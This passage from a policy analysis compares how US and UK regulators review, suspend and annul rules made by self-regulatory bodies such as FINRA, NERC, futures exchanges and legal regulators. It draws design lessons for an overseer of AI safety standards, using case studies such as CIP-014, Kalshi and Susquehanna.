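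The suspension is not retroactive. Whatever members did under the new rule while it was in force remains valid, and a court cannot review the decision to suspend. Any system of later annulment must decide how to treat firms that relied on a rule before it was annulled. If AI regulation followed the SEC's approach, a developer could keep on the market a model it had released while the rule was in force, unless the regime provided otherwise.

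The proceedings that follow a suspension have the usual deadlines. Default approval appears to apply here too, so if the SEC missed a deadline, the suspended rule would come back into force despite the concerns that led the SEC to suspend it.

### Filing on both tracks at once

In an emergency, Section 19 also lets the SEC put a change into force summarily if this seems necessary to protect investors, keep markets orderly or safeguard securities and funds. The rule-maker must file the change promptly afterwards.

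Clearing agencies have another option. Some also clear products that are not securities, such as futures, and may need to change a rule quickly to keep those markets orderly. If the change also significantly affects securities clearing, the agency can make it effective on filing but must submit it for approval within 15 days. The change stays in effect while the SEC considers it. This resembles the temporary route suggested above for stricter AI safeguards.

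Rule 19b-4 also lets the SEC approve an exchange's rules for a whole class of derivatives in advance. Once the SEC has approved the trading rules, procedures and listing standards for that class, the exchange can list a new product in it without filing a rule change, as long as it has a surveillance program for the class. The exchange reports the product within five business days after trading starts. An overseer of AI rules could similarly approve once the method for choosing safety tests and let the rule-maker replace individual tests.

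### A test for systemic risk

Most of these categories depend on a rule's subject. Since the Dodd-Frank Act, clearing agencies that a federal council has designated as systemically important have also faced a test based on risk. They must give the SEC advance notice of any change that could materially affect the nature or level of the risks they present, and the SEC then decides whether to object. A change qualifies if there is a "reasonable possibility" that it could affect essential clearing functions or the overall risk. Examples in the rule include changes to default procedures, system safeguards, governance and financial resources.

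This is fairly close to sorting AI rules by expected harm. The test has also caught few changes. The SEC counted 77 advance notices from 2017 into 2025 and, with four agencies now in the category, calculates an average of about two per agency per year. We can't tell from the count alone whether the agencies missed some changes that met the test. Still, it suggests that a risk-based test need not send every rule to the slow track, even when the threshold is only a reasonable possibility.

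In its 2001 *Proposed Rule Changes of Self-Regulatory Organizations*, the SEC proposed moving most trading rules to the fast track, so that they would take effect immediately, and publishing a release on each proposed change within 10 business days of receiving it. The SEC argued that quicker changes would encourage innovation and competition among exchanges. The plan would have replaced Rule 19b-4 with Rule 19b-6, but SROs still file under Rule 19b-4.

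### Changing a rule after the 60 days

After the 60 days, the SEC loses its quick remedy and has to use a separate power under Section 19(c), which allows it to abrogate, add to or delete from FINRA's rules at any time. It can do so to ensure that FINRA is run fairly, to bring the rules into line with the Act, or otherwise to further the Act's purposes.

This power goes further than remand because the SEC writes the new text itself. It is also slower to use, because the SEC has to publish the proposed wording with its reasons, accept written comments, and let interested people speak and keep a transcript of what they say. When it adopts the amendment, it must explain the factual basis and address any disputed facts. The amendment then becomes part of FINRA's rules, not the SEC's. The power does not extend to registered clearing agencies.

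None of these steps has a deadline. The SEC's recent accounts of its filing workload also don't include how often it has used the power, so we can't tell from them whether the power is routine or dormant. The procedure makes the SEC unlikely to use it to fix a small mistake in a fee schedule.

The SEC can suspend a rule almost at once if a defect shows up in the second week, but if the defect shows up in the fourth month, the SEC must go through a full rulemaking while the rule stays in force. As the earlier calculation showed, slower annulment strengthens the case for prior approval, so rules whose faults take a long time to appear should go to the approval track more readily. Many AI rules may fit this description, since a weaker test for dangerous capabilities might do no visible damage until a developer releases a model that the old test would have caught.

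A designer could also lengthen the window. Financial firms have good reason to want certainty after two months, because they build systems and sign contracts around the rules. AI developers would have similar reasons, but a window that stays open for a year, or reopens when new evidence of danger appears, would let the overseer respond quickly to a problem that emerges late.

### Three filings

FINRA filed rule change SR-FINRA-2021-024 in 2021. The SEC's approval order appeared in the Federal Register on June 6, 2022, at least five months later. The first stage of review can last only 90 days from publication of the proposed change, so the SEC had probably opened proceedings. The SEC approved the change "as modified by Amendment No. 1", so the approved text differed from FINRA's original filing. A staff member signed the order for the Division of Trading and Markets under authority the commissioners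 had delegated.

Stock exchanges also use the immediate track under the same statute. On June 3, 2026, the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) announced a change to the certificate of incorporation of the exchange's parent company. The change had already taken effect. The SEC had 60 days from the filing date to suspend it, so that period ended by the beginning of August at the latest.

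Another exchange, Cboe, used the non-controversial category to change the spacing between strike prices for options on a gold fund. The SEC published the proposal for comment. This kind of change is a good candidate for the fast track because a mistake would be easy to notice and reverse.

### How many filings the SEC receives

In 2024, 36 SROs filed 1,719 proposed rule changes, or about seven per working day. SEC staff estimate that 137 of them (8%) were novel or complex. They also estimate that an SRO spends 34 hours preparing an ordinary filing and 129 hours on a novel or complex one, though these two estimates date from 2004.

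The SEC publishes these totals to calculate the paperwork burden of its rule, not to measure the quality of its review. The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2022) allows a rough comparison with 2021.

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | About 1,460 | 1,719 |
| Withdrawn | 274 (19%) | 590 (34%) |
| Disapproved | 20 (1.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |

The 2021 total is approximate, based on an average of 34 filings at each of 43 SROs. The 2024 figures have a more serious problem because the SEC's calculation uses 590 withdrawals and 5 disapprovals, but its footnote gives 274 and 20, the same numbers as in the 2022 notice. The same mismatch appears in the SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2026). The SEC most likely updated the main text and left the old footnotes in place. If the footnotes are right, SROs withdrew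 16% of their 2024 filings and the SEC disapproved 1.2%.

These accounts do not separate the two tracks or count suspensions, so a designer can't learn from them what share of changes took immediate effect or how often the SEC intervened afterwards. Both numbers would be more useful than the total, because the SEC would need quite different staffing if it suspended changes every week than if it never did.

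### Is approval a rubber stamp?

The SEC refused five of 1,719 filings, which suggests that it approves rules with little scrutiny. The review process gives the same impression, since SROs draft their own public notices and a rule is approved automatically if the SEC misses its deadline. Thomas, who supports this model for AI, concedes that SEC commissioners struggle to monitor the many changes submitted.

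The 0.3% figure understates how often the SEC refuses approval, because the total includes changes that took effect immediately without needing it. If only 137 filings had needed approval, the same as the number of novel or complex ones, the five refusals would be 3.6%. The true number of approval filings is probably higher, which would make the rate lower, but the rate is small in either case.

Defenders of the system can reply that weak filings rarely reach the point of refusal. An SRO that hears objections from SEC staff or the public can amend its proposal, as FINRA did in the 2021 case, or withdraw it. Withdrawing spares both sides a formal dispute and spares the SRO a published order against it. The Cato Institute also reports that the SEC has used informal pressure to shape how SROs behave. Its complaint is nearly the opposite of the rubber-stamp charge. It argues that federal control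 has grown so much that what is called self-regulation is now federal administration.

In 2024, SROs withdrew 118 filings for every one the SEC disapproved, which gives this reply some support. If even a tenth of that year's withdrawals followed an SEC objection, the staff informally stopped or delayed 59 filings, about twelve times as many as the SEC disapproved.

But the total doesn't show why filings were withdrawn. An SRO may have found a typing error, changed its business plans or refiled the same proposal a week later. Some withdrawn filings may have been on the immediate track, where the change was already in force. Amendments are also ambiguous, because an amendment can fix a serious flaw or a cross-reference. The SEC approved SR-FINRA-2021-024 in modified form, which shows that the text changed but not that the SEC improved it.

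The low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence for the charge, and the high withdrawal rate is only slightly better evidence against it. Better evidence should be available, because Rule 19b-4 requires each SRO to keep a public file of its filings, comment letters and written correspondence about them. A researcher could sample approval filings, compare the first text with the last, and check whether the important changes followed a comment from the SEC. This method would miss conversations that left no written record, which is a serious limitation if much of the pressure is informal.

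An overseer of AI rules could avoid most of this uncertainty by recording, for each withdrawn or amended filing, whether its own staff had objected and whether the rule-maker refiled. If it supervised a single AI standards body, it would have far fewer filings to record than the SEC. The SROs that filed any rule changes in 2024 averaged 48 each, so an equally active AI body would file about one a week. Many of those would probably take longer to review than a change to the spacing of option prices.

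## Approving every rule or letting the rule-maker certify its own: electricity and futures

The SEC splits FINRA's filings between two tracks, but two other American regulators each use a single track for nearly everything. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve every reliability standard for the electricity grid before it becomes binding. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) lets a futures exchange certify that its own rule or product is lawful and put it into effect after a short wait.

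### From voluntary to mandatory grid standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the standards for the bulk-power system, which includes the transmission network and the generation needed to keep it reliable, but not local distribution. First and Faugust (2025) describe how these standards went from voluntary to mandatory in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*. NERC's predecessor was formed in 1968, after a large blackout in 1965, and relied on peer pressure to get utilities to comply. In 1997 an advisory panel recommended mandatory standards, and the organization redesigned itself, borrowing heavily from the SEC's model for self-regulatory organizations.

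Congress passed the necessary law only after the blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to more than 50 million people and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout. In 2005 Congress added Section 215 to the Federal Power Act, and in 2006 FERC certified NERC as the national rule-maker.

### What FERC can do to a standard

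Under Section 215, NERC files each new or amended standard with FERC. FERC may approve the standard if it finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on a standard's effect on competition. If FERC disapproves any part of a standard, it must remand the standard to NERC.

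FERC can also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter, though it cannot write the standard itself. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, an article published by the Energy Bar Association, examines how detailed such an order can be. If FERC describes the change it wants in enough detail, it has more or less rewritten the standard, which the law does not allow. FERC has pointed out that the industry can comment on a proposed order, ask for a rehearing and use its own expertise when NERC drafts the response.

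*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) borrows this power for an AI overseer. Thomas argues that FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. That seems a little too strong, because Section 215 lets FERC take "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to make it comply with an order. But FERC cannot put its own text into force, even if NERC keeps sending back a weak one.

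Section 215 sets no deadline for FERC's decision, and no standard takes effect unless FERC approves it. In *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards NERC proposed, so the other 24 did not become mandatory at that point.

FERC has more control over NERC's rules of procedure, since NERC needs its approval to change them and FERC can also propose changes itself. A penalty can take effect on the 31st day after NERC files it, and an appeal to FERC does not suspend it unless FERC says so, so even this regime uses later review for individual decisions.

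### The physical security standard

On March 7, 2014, FERC found that physical attacks on the grid could cause cascading failures and that no existing standard specifically required protection against them. It gave NERC 90 days to file a standard requiring grid owners to identify their critical facilities, assess the threats to them, adopt a security plan and have someone else check the work. NERC called its standard CIP-014. The dates below come from FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), NERC's project page and Balch's *FERC Approves Reliability Standard CIP-014-2* (2015), a law firm's note.

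| Date | Step | Days since FERC's order |
|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2014 | NERC's board adopts the standard | 67 |
| May 23, 2014 | NERC files it with FERC | 77 |
| July 17, 2014 | FERC proposes to approve it and order two changes | 132 |
| November 20, 2014 | FERC approves it and orders one change | 258 |
| July 14, 2015 | FERC approves the corrected version | 494 |
| October 1, 2015 | Start date set for the original version | 573 |

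NERC met the deadline by shortening its comment and voting periods. FERC then reviewed the standard for 181 days, more than twice as long as NERC had spent writing it. FERC held a public rulemaking, which drew 33 sets of initial comments and six replies.

The main dispute was over the word "widespread". NERC's text covered facilities whose loss could cause "widespread instability". FERC objected that NERC had not defined the word and that owners could use it to leave critical facilities off their lists. NERC accepted that the phrase needed work but wanted the option of clearer wording, so that the standard would not extend to purely local problems. FERC let NERC either delete the word or propose an alternative. FERC also dropped its plan to let government authorities add facilities to an owner's list, after deciding that targeted audits would be enough.

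FERC (2015) denied a rehearing in April, and NERC deleted the word. FERC approved the new version 236 days after ordering the change, but 79 days before the original was due to take effect. By approving the original standard and ordering a correction, FERC avoided sending the whole text back, which would have left the grid without a standard for longer. It did the same in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024). An overseer of AI rules could use this remedy when a new safeguard is flawed but better than nothing.

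### How long a standard usually takes

NERC filed CIP-014 unusually quickly, in 77 days. In 2023 FERC ordered standards for inverter-based resources, such as solar farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through power electronics. NERC filed one of the resulting petitions on November 4, 2025, according to FERC (2026), about two years after the order. The comparison is rough because the later project was broader and more technical, and a single petition doesn't establish an average. But NERC had trouble finding trends in its *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation Regarding 2023 Revisions* (2025), which examined projects developed during 2024, because projects lasted longer than the period it covered.

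FERC's review took only a small part of the total time in the inverter case. Its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on February 24, 112 days after the petition. The approval of the cold-weather standard appeared less than five months after NERC filed the standard.

Most of the delay comes earlier, inside NERC. Anyone can propose a standard, but a committee has to accept the proposal, a team has to draft the text and answer comments, and the industry has to vote for it before NERC's board adopts it. The voters belong to ten segments, including transmission owners, generators and electricity users.

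NERC tried to speed this up in 2023, with little success. Shorter repeat comment periods saved 45 days across all the projects it examined, and skipping one final ballot saved another 10. But among proposals recommended for the quicker kind of comment period, the share for which the committee chose the slower kind rose from 19% to 83%, which added about 105 working days. Half of the high-priority projects involved requests for waivers to go faster than even the new rules allowed.

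NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a task force's white paper, reports that membership of the voting body fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024. In 2024 the normal process twice failed to produce a standard that FERC had ordered. Both times NERC's board completed the standard using a special power that it had held for more than a decade but had not used before 2024.

Reforming the process is slow too, because changes to the standards manual need a two-thirds vote of the same industry body, then approval from NERC's board and FERC. The first draft of the 2023 changes won only 37.7%. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (2026), by MRO, one of NERC's regional bodies, describes a larger package that includes simpler voting and a faster route for urgent standards. NERC was still collecting comments on the package in June 2026, more than four years after its board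 first asked for a quicker process.

Protection can also come long after approval. A commissioner who voted for an emergency operations standard complained about its timetable in a statement published by FERC. The standard would take effect at least six months after approval, and companies would have at least 30 months after that to comply with the new provisions.

A designer who wants prior approval for AI rules should therefore set deadlines for drafting and compliance as well as for review. The length of the review still matters because if approval takes 181 days, as it did for CIP-014, the break-even point in the earlier formula rises from 893 to about 1,916, so fewer rules are worth holding back for approval. Section 215 also provides no way for a standard to take effect provisionally while FERC considers it, even if the standard tightens a safeguard, as CIP-014 did.

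### How futures exchanges certify their own rules

Futures are contracts to trade something later at a price agreed now. The CFTC used to approve each new futures contract before an exchange could list it. In 2000 Congress replaced that system with self-certification. The exchange files the new rule or contract with a statement that it complies with the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's regulations. The exchange must also explain the filing and post it on its website. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act gave the CFTC more time to examine rules.

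| Filing | When it can take effect | How the CFTC can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Certified product | The next business day | A stay during proceedings over a false certification or to change the contract's terms |
| Certified rule | After 10 business days | A stay of up to 90 days, then an objection |
| Product or rule sent for approval | On approval, or after 45 days if the CFTC does nothing | Refusal if it violates the law |

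The CFTC can stay a certified rule if the rule raises novel or complex issues, if the exchange has not explained it adequately, or if it may be inconsistent with the law. The public then has 30 days to comment. When the stay ends, the rule takes effect unless the CFTC has objected that it is inconsistent with the law, so the CFTC cannot block a rule just because it is complex.

An exchange can instead ask for approval. The CFTC normally has 45 days to review the request and can take another 45 for a novel or complex filing. This is slower, but the exchange gets a government decision it can cite if someone later challenges the product. In an emergency, an exchange can put a rule into effect first and certify it within 24 hours.

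One exception is that an exchange needs the CFTC's approval before it materially changes the terms of contracts that traders already hold for certain farm commodities, such as wheat and corn. A trader who bought wheat for delivery in July under one set of terms could lose money if the exchange changed them in May.

### Kalshi's event contracts

An event contract pays out according to whether something happens. One might pay a dollar if a given party wins the House of Representatives and nothing otherwise. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the CFTC prohibit event contracts it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve certain subjects, including war, terrorism, gaming and activity illegal under federal or state law. The CFTC's rules give it 90 days to review a contract on one of these subjects, during which it asks the exchange to suspend trading.

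In June 2023 Kalshi, an exchange that specializes in event contracts, certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC opened a review and prohibited them that September. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal district judge ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, so the CFTC had no power to prohibit them on those grounds.

The CFTC appealed and asked the appeals court to put the ruling on hold. The court refused on October 2 because the agency had not shown that trading would cause irreparable harm in the meantime. Kalshi opened trading about a month before the election. The contracts had paid out long before the CFTC abandoned its appeal in May 2025, so a win by then would have come too late to stop them.

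Kalshi began offering contracts on sports in January 2025, again by certifying them, and this time the CFTC did not prohibit them. Regulators in Nevada, New Jersey and Maryland ordered Kalshi to stop, arguing that it was running unlicensed sports betting. Kalshi replied that federal law puts its contracts under the CFTC alone. In 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey sided with Kalshi and one in Maryland sided with the state, while a judge in Nevada first protected Kalshi and then withdrew the protection in November. Appeals were pending at the end of that year, so the law was not yet settled.

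Certification made this dispute harder to settle. The CFTC had let the sports contracts trade without deciding whether they were lawful, so the judges had no reasoned agency decision to uphold or overturn. If Kalshi had needed approval, the CFTC would have had to take a position before the first trade. But requiring approval might not have kept the contracts off the market, because the CFTC, which chose not to prohibit them, might also have approved them. It also would not have settled the states' objections.

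### What speaks for each regime

Certification is much faster. A new futures product can start trading the next day, and one that fails usually does little harm because traders ignore it. Certification also lets the CFTC concentrate on the filings that worry it, but staff have only one business day to spot them, which is very little time for a product nobody has seen before.

FERC has to decide every filing, but the burden is lighter than it sounds because NERC's drafting and voting remove many weak proposals first. NERC reports that few standards are challenged after filing. It has an interest in defending its own model, but the claim is plausible because so much argument takes place beforehand. An AI standards body with a small staff and no such process would send its overseer rougher drafts, and the overseer would need more people to review them.

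The regimes also differ in who has to justify their position. NERC has to persuade FERC that a standard is good enough, and FERC can withhold approval if it is unsure. Under certification, the exchange only has to assert that its rule is lawful, and the CFTC has to find the problem, act within the deadline and defend its objection in court. The CFTC lost the election case because the contracts did not fit the categories Congress had listed. An overseer of AI rules could easily lose for the same reason if its law listed today's dangers and a developer introduced a new one.

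Mistakes are also harder to undo in electricity than in futures. If FERC approved a bad security standard, utilities might spend years building to it, and annulling the standard would not refund them. Futures exchanges can often reverse a mistake more easily by closing a contract to new trades and letting it expire, but traders who already hold it may still lose money. The exception for farm contracts addresses this with a test of whether anyone already depends on the old terms. An AI regime could apply the same test to changes in release conditions, since hospitals or software companies may have built on a model by the time an overseer objects. It would also have to consider people who never chose to rely on the model, because a dangerous release can harm them too.

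## Grounds for refusing or annulling a rule, and what follows

An overseer can act only on the grounds the law gives it, as the CFTC's defeat over Kalshi's election contracts showed. If those grounds are few, it sometimes has to let a dangerous rule stand. But an overseer that may refuse any rule it dislikes is close to being the rule-maker itself.

### Six grounds, from narrow to wide

Suppose an AI standards body requires developers to test whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and later exempts models below a certain size. The exemption could be defective in six ways.

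| Ground | What the overseer asks | How the exemption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of competence | Did the rule-maker have the power to make this rule? | The law lets the body choose test methods, but not which models to test |
| Breach of procedure | Did it take the required steps? | The body skipped a compulsory consultation |
| Conflict with a higher rule | Does the rule contradict the law above it? | The law requires a test for every frontier model |
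| Misuse of power | Did the rule-maker have an improper purpose? | The body set the size limit to help one member beat a rival |
| Inadequate reasons or evidence | Do the known facts support the rule? | The body relied on one developer's unpublished study |
| Disagreement on the merits | Is this a good rule? | The evidence is sound, but the overseer thinks the remaining risk is too high |

An overseer can check mostly by comparing documents whether a rule-maker had the authority to make a rule, followed the required procedure and avoided conflict with a higher rule. Misuse of power depends on motive, which is hard to prove, so overseers probably reject fewer rules on this ground than its place in the table suggests. To judge the evidence for a rule or its merits, an overseer needs people who know how dangerous small models can be.

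Article 263 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) takes the narrow approach. It lets the EU's Court of Justice review acts of EU institutions and agencies for lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the Treaties or related law, and misuse of powers. The list does not include weak evidence or bad policy, though a court may treat a missing explanation as a breach of procedure. An overseer limited to these grounds could not annul the exemption merely because it was reckless.

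Article 263 also limits who can bring a case. EU governments, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge any reviewable act. A company or individual generally has to show that the act concerns them directly and, for many acts, individually. The time limit is two months, usually from publication or notification.

Similar limits on who can sue would work badly for rules that loosen AI safeguards. A developer burdened by a strict rule could sue and would have reason to, but developers benefit when a standards body relaxes a rule. A member of the public who faces slightly more risk along with everyone else would struggle to show individual concern. The regime therefore needs someone who can challenge a rule on the public's behalf, or an overseer that can open a review without a complaint.

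### The Legal Services Board's list

The Legal Services Board (LSB) oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers in England and Wales. Under Schedule 4 of the United Kingdom's *Legal Services Act 2007*, these regulators need its approval before they change their rules, but the LSB may refuse only if it is satisfied that at least one of these is true:

- approval would harm the Act's regulatory objectives
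- approval would break the law, or leave the regulator without the governance, competence or resources the Act requires
- approval would be contrary to the public interest
- the change would let the regulator authorise people for legal work outside its remit
- the change would let it license businesses for work outside its remit
- the regulator has not followed the correct procedure, or is unlikely to

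The grounds on remit and procedure are narrow, but the public-interest ground almost lets the LSB refuse a rule for being bad. The Act limits this power by requiring the LSB to publish its reasons for a refusal and by allowing it to refuse part of an application while approving the rest.

The Legal Services Board (LSB) has 28 days to approve a regulator's application to change its rules or issue a warning notice that it may refuse. The LSB can extend this period to 90 days on its own authority. A warning notice gives it another 12 months, or 18 at most. During that time it can seek outside advice, which it must show to the regulator and publish. If the LSB misses the deadline at either stage, the change counts as approved.

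The LSB can also publish a direction exempting individual changes or classes of changes from approval. If anyone disputes whether a change needs approval, the LSB decides. FINRA, by contrast, designates its own rule changes for immediate effect. The British arrangement protects better against a rule-maker that wants to avoid scrutiny, but it relies on the overseer not to exempt too much.

### A partial refusal

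In July 2014 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates most lawyers in England and Wales, asked to reduce the insurance that law firms must carry against claims for their mistakes. The minimum would have fallen from £2 million per claim, or £3 million for incorporated firms, to £500,000. Firms would also have had to assess how much cover they needed and buy it.

In August the LSB issued a warning notice saying the cut could arguably harm consumers' interests, according to the law firm RPC's *No reason to delay October 2014 renewal for solicitors*. In November the LSB approved the new duty and refused the cut. Its chief executive said in *LSB publishes its SRA PII application decision* (2014) that the evidence for the proposed figures had not persuaded the board. He added that it was not clear a minimum was needed at all.

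This explanation does not fit the Act well. The Act requires the LSB to be satisfied that a change meets a ground for refusal, and a weak case for £500,000 does not prove that £500,000 is harmful. The LSB did have a formal basis for refusing, because it found that the cut met the criteria for refusal. But this case suggests that a regulator that submits a weakly supported application bears more of the burden of proof in practice than the Act implies.

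The partial refusal also produced a combination that the SRA had not proposed. The SRA wanted a lower minimum together with individual assessment, but firms got individual assessment on top of the old minimum. The same could happen if an AI standards body proposed replacing a fixed safety threshold with case-by-case judgement by evaluators. If the overseer approved the case-by-case judgement but kept the threshold, the resulting rule would be stricter than both the old rule and the proposed one. That may be a good result, but the overseer would have come close to writing the rule itself.

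Refusals now seem rare. The Legal Services Board's *Closed applications* lists 25 applications received from May 28, 2024 to May 29, 2026. The board granted 22, ten of them within the first 28 days, and the regulators withdrew the other three. Two of those regulators later reapplied successfully. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers withdrew a new competence code in February 2025, refiled in August and got approval in October. The Institute of Chartered Accountants withdrew changes to its governance in September 2024 and got approval for a new version a year later.

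The list does not give reasons for the withdrawals, but it lets an outsider follow a proposal from one filing to the next, which the SEC's annual totals do not. The SRA withdrew the third application, on complaints handling, two days before the LSB's deadline, which raises the suspicion that it expected an unfavourable decision.

### Susquehanna and the overseer that trusted the process

In *Susquehanna International Group, LLP v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on what the SEC must do before it can find a rule change consistent with the law.

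The case concerned the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), the only clearing agency for options listed on American exchanges. Five of the twelve options exchanges owned it in equal shares. OCC charged fees to its clearing members, the firms that settle trades for customers, and before 2014 it refunded any surplus to them. That year it decided that its $25 million in reserves was too little. It wanted another $222 million immediately and $117 million more on call.

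The five owners would provide the money and in return receive about half of the surplus fees as dividends. The SEC approved the plan. A clearing member, a trading firm and two exchanges with no stake in OCC challenged the approval in court, arguing among other things that the dividends overpaid the owners at everyone else's expense.

The court did not decide whether they were right, because the SEC had never properly examined the question. In its order, the SEC said only that OCC's board had found the dividends reasonable with help from independent experts. The SEC did not appear to know who the experts were or to have seen their analysis. In court, it relied instead on the negotiations within OCC's board, where a large majority had backed the plan.

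The judges found those negotiations less balanced than the SEC had claimed. Only four of the nine directors representing clearing members voted for the plan. The owners sat on the board that set the dividends they would receive, and the other exchanges had no seats. In any case, if a normal board process were enough for approval, the SEC could approve almost anything OCC proposed.

The court found similar failures elsewhere in the order. The SEC had accepted OCC's capital target on OCC's word and had considered the fees charged at the start of the year without the refunds at the end. The SEC had also misdescribed a clause of the plan. If OCC drew on the backup capital and did not repay it within 24 months, refunds would end permanently but dividends could resume. The SEC had written that both would end.

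After the court sent the decision back, the SEC reversed itself and disapproved the plan, which had been in operation the whole time. The disapproval came in February 2019, four years after OCC had filed the plan. Even with new submissions from both sides, the SEC could not tell whether OCC had followed its own bylaw on notifying the other exchanges, or whether the plan burdened competition unnecessarily, so it concluded that OCC had not met its burden of proof.

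### Who has to prove what

An overseer will often be unable to tell whether a rule is harmful, and the burden of proof then decides the outcome. The SEC disapproved OCC's plan for lack of information, but the LSB would have had to approve a change if it had lacked the same information. Its *Statutory framework for applications to the LSB for approval of changes* confirms that it must approve a change unless it is satisfied that a ground for refusal applies.

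The overseer also needs to know how sure it has to be. Let *p* be the chance that a rule is bad, *B* the loss from approving a bad rule and *G* the loss from refusing a good one. Refusal is better when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which means when

*p* > *G* / (*B* + *G*)

If approving a bad rule does as much harm as refusing a good one, the overseer should refuse when the rule is more likely bad than good. If approving a bad rule does 19 times as much harm, the overseer should refuse whenever the chance that the rule is bad is above 5%. Requiring the overseer to be convinced of harm before it refuses therefore suits rules where the two mistakes are about equally harmful. That may be true of rules on insurance for law firms, but it is almost certainly not true of a rule that weakens a test for biological weapons.

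For AI rules, the burden of proof could depend on whether a change loosens or tightens a safeguard. A standards body would have to show that loosening a safeguard is safe enough, while an overseer would have to show that a stricter safeguard does harm in order to block it.

A heavy burden of proof could keep outdated rules in place, because nobody can prove a new test method safe for models that don't exist yet. The overseer can partly address this by asking for evidence the rule-maker can produce. For example, the rule-maker could run the old and new tests on ten existing models and report which dangerous abilities each test missed.

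### How much expertise should count

Susquehanna does not require an overseer to repeat all of a rule-maker's work. The SEC could have done its own analysis or critically reviewed OCC's. Critical review is the realistic option for an AI overseer with a small staff, but the overseer would need the underlying data and the names of the people who produced it. A summary stating that independent experts were satisfied would not be enough.

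In a more recent Eleventh Circuit case, *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the SEC's approval of a new options market run by the exchange IEX survived a challenge. IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so that the fastest traders cannot profit from prices that are a fraction of a second out of date. Citadel, a trading firm that accounts for about 30% of trading in options on shares, argued among other things that the SEC had not shown this problem exists in options markets.

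The SEC had given its own reasons for thinking that it does. American exchanges list about 1.5 million options but only 11,000 shares, so a change in one share price can force traders to update hundreds or thousands of option prices. The court rejected all of Citadel's arguments in May 2026. The contrast with Susquehanna proves little by itself, because cases differ in many ways, but it fits the view that courts more readily accept a technical judgement when the overseer has explained it.

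An overseer must decide how far to trust the rule-maker, as FERC does when it gives "due weight" to NERC's expertise. That weight should probably vary with the claim. A standards body earns some trust when it reports how often a test misses a known danger and supplies the results, but it has no special expertise in how much danger the public should accept. Its opinion deserves the least weight on questions where its members stand to gain, as OCC's owners did from the dividends.

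### Nasdaq and the limits of the statute

A rule that the statute does not allow is invalid, even if good evidence supports it. In August 2021 the SEC approved the Nasdaq stock exchange's rules on the diversity of company boards. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Fifth Circuit Vacates Order Approving Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules*, listed companies had to publish figures on their directors each year. They also had to either have at least two diverse directors, one a woman and one who was LGBTQ+ or from an underrepresented minority, or explain why they did not.

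The Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment challenged the approval in the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court. A three-judge panel upheld it in October 2023. The full court then reheard the case and annulled the approval by a vote of nine to eight on December 11, 2024 (Cahill, *En Banc Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC’s Approval of Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules*, 2025).

The Fifth Circuit majority held that Nasdaq's board diversity rules were inconsistent with the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, according to BCLP's *Nasdaq concedes invalidation of board diversity rule by divided fifth circuit* (2024). Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. Nasdaq said the day after the ruling that it would not seek further review, and its listed companies no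 longer had to publish their board diversity figures.

The defect therefore differed in kind from the one in Susquehanna. The SEC could try to repair its order on OCC by doing the missing analysis, but on the majority's reading no analysis could have given it the power to approve Nasdaq's rules, because an overseer's approval cannot extend a rule-maker's powers beyond the statute.

This limit could keep an AI standards body set up to prevent catastrophes from drifting into unrelated subjects. But it is hard to predict how courts will apply it, since the panel and the full court disagreed and one vote decided the outcome. According to Dechert's *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Nasdaq Diversity Disclosure Rule* (2024), the court took a narrow view of the proper scope of disclosure rules. If other courts took the same view, they might strike down rules requiring AI developers to publish safety information,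 unless the statute clearly named disclosure as one of its purposes.

### Choosing a remedy

Once an overseer or a court has found a defect, it may have several ways to deal with it.

| Remedy | Effect on the rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It never takes effect | The old rule stays, even if it is worse |
| Remand | The rule-maker has to revise it | A rule already in force may stay there for years |
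| Suspension | It stops temporarily | Developers may have to adapt twice |
| Partial annulment | Only the faulty part ends | The rest may not work alone |
| Annulment from now on | It ends on the day of the decision | Harmful acts already done under it remain lawful |
| Annulment from the start | The law treats it as never valid | People who obeyed it are suddenly in breach |
| Delayed annulment | It ends on a later date | People may rush to use it before then |
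| Rewriting by the overseer | The overseer's text replaces it | Nobody outside may review the new text |

The D.C. Circuit remanded the case to the SEC and left OCC's plan in force. It weighed the seriousness of the SEC's errors against the disruption of annulling an approval that the SEC might grant again after a proper analysis. The challengers themselves had called unwinding the plan a "logistical nightmare". The SEC and OCC also assured the court that they could still unwind the plan later, and nobody argued that waiting would make this much harder.

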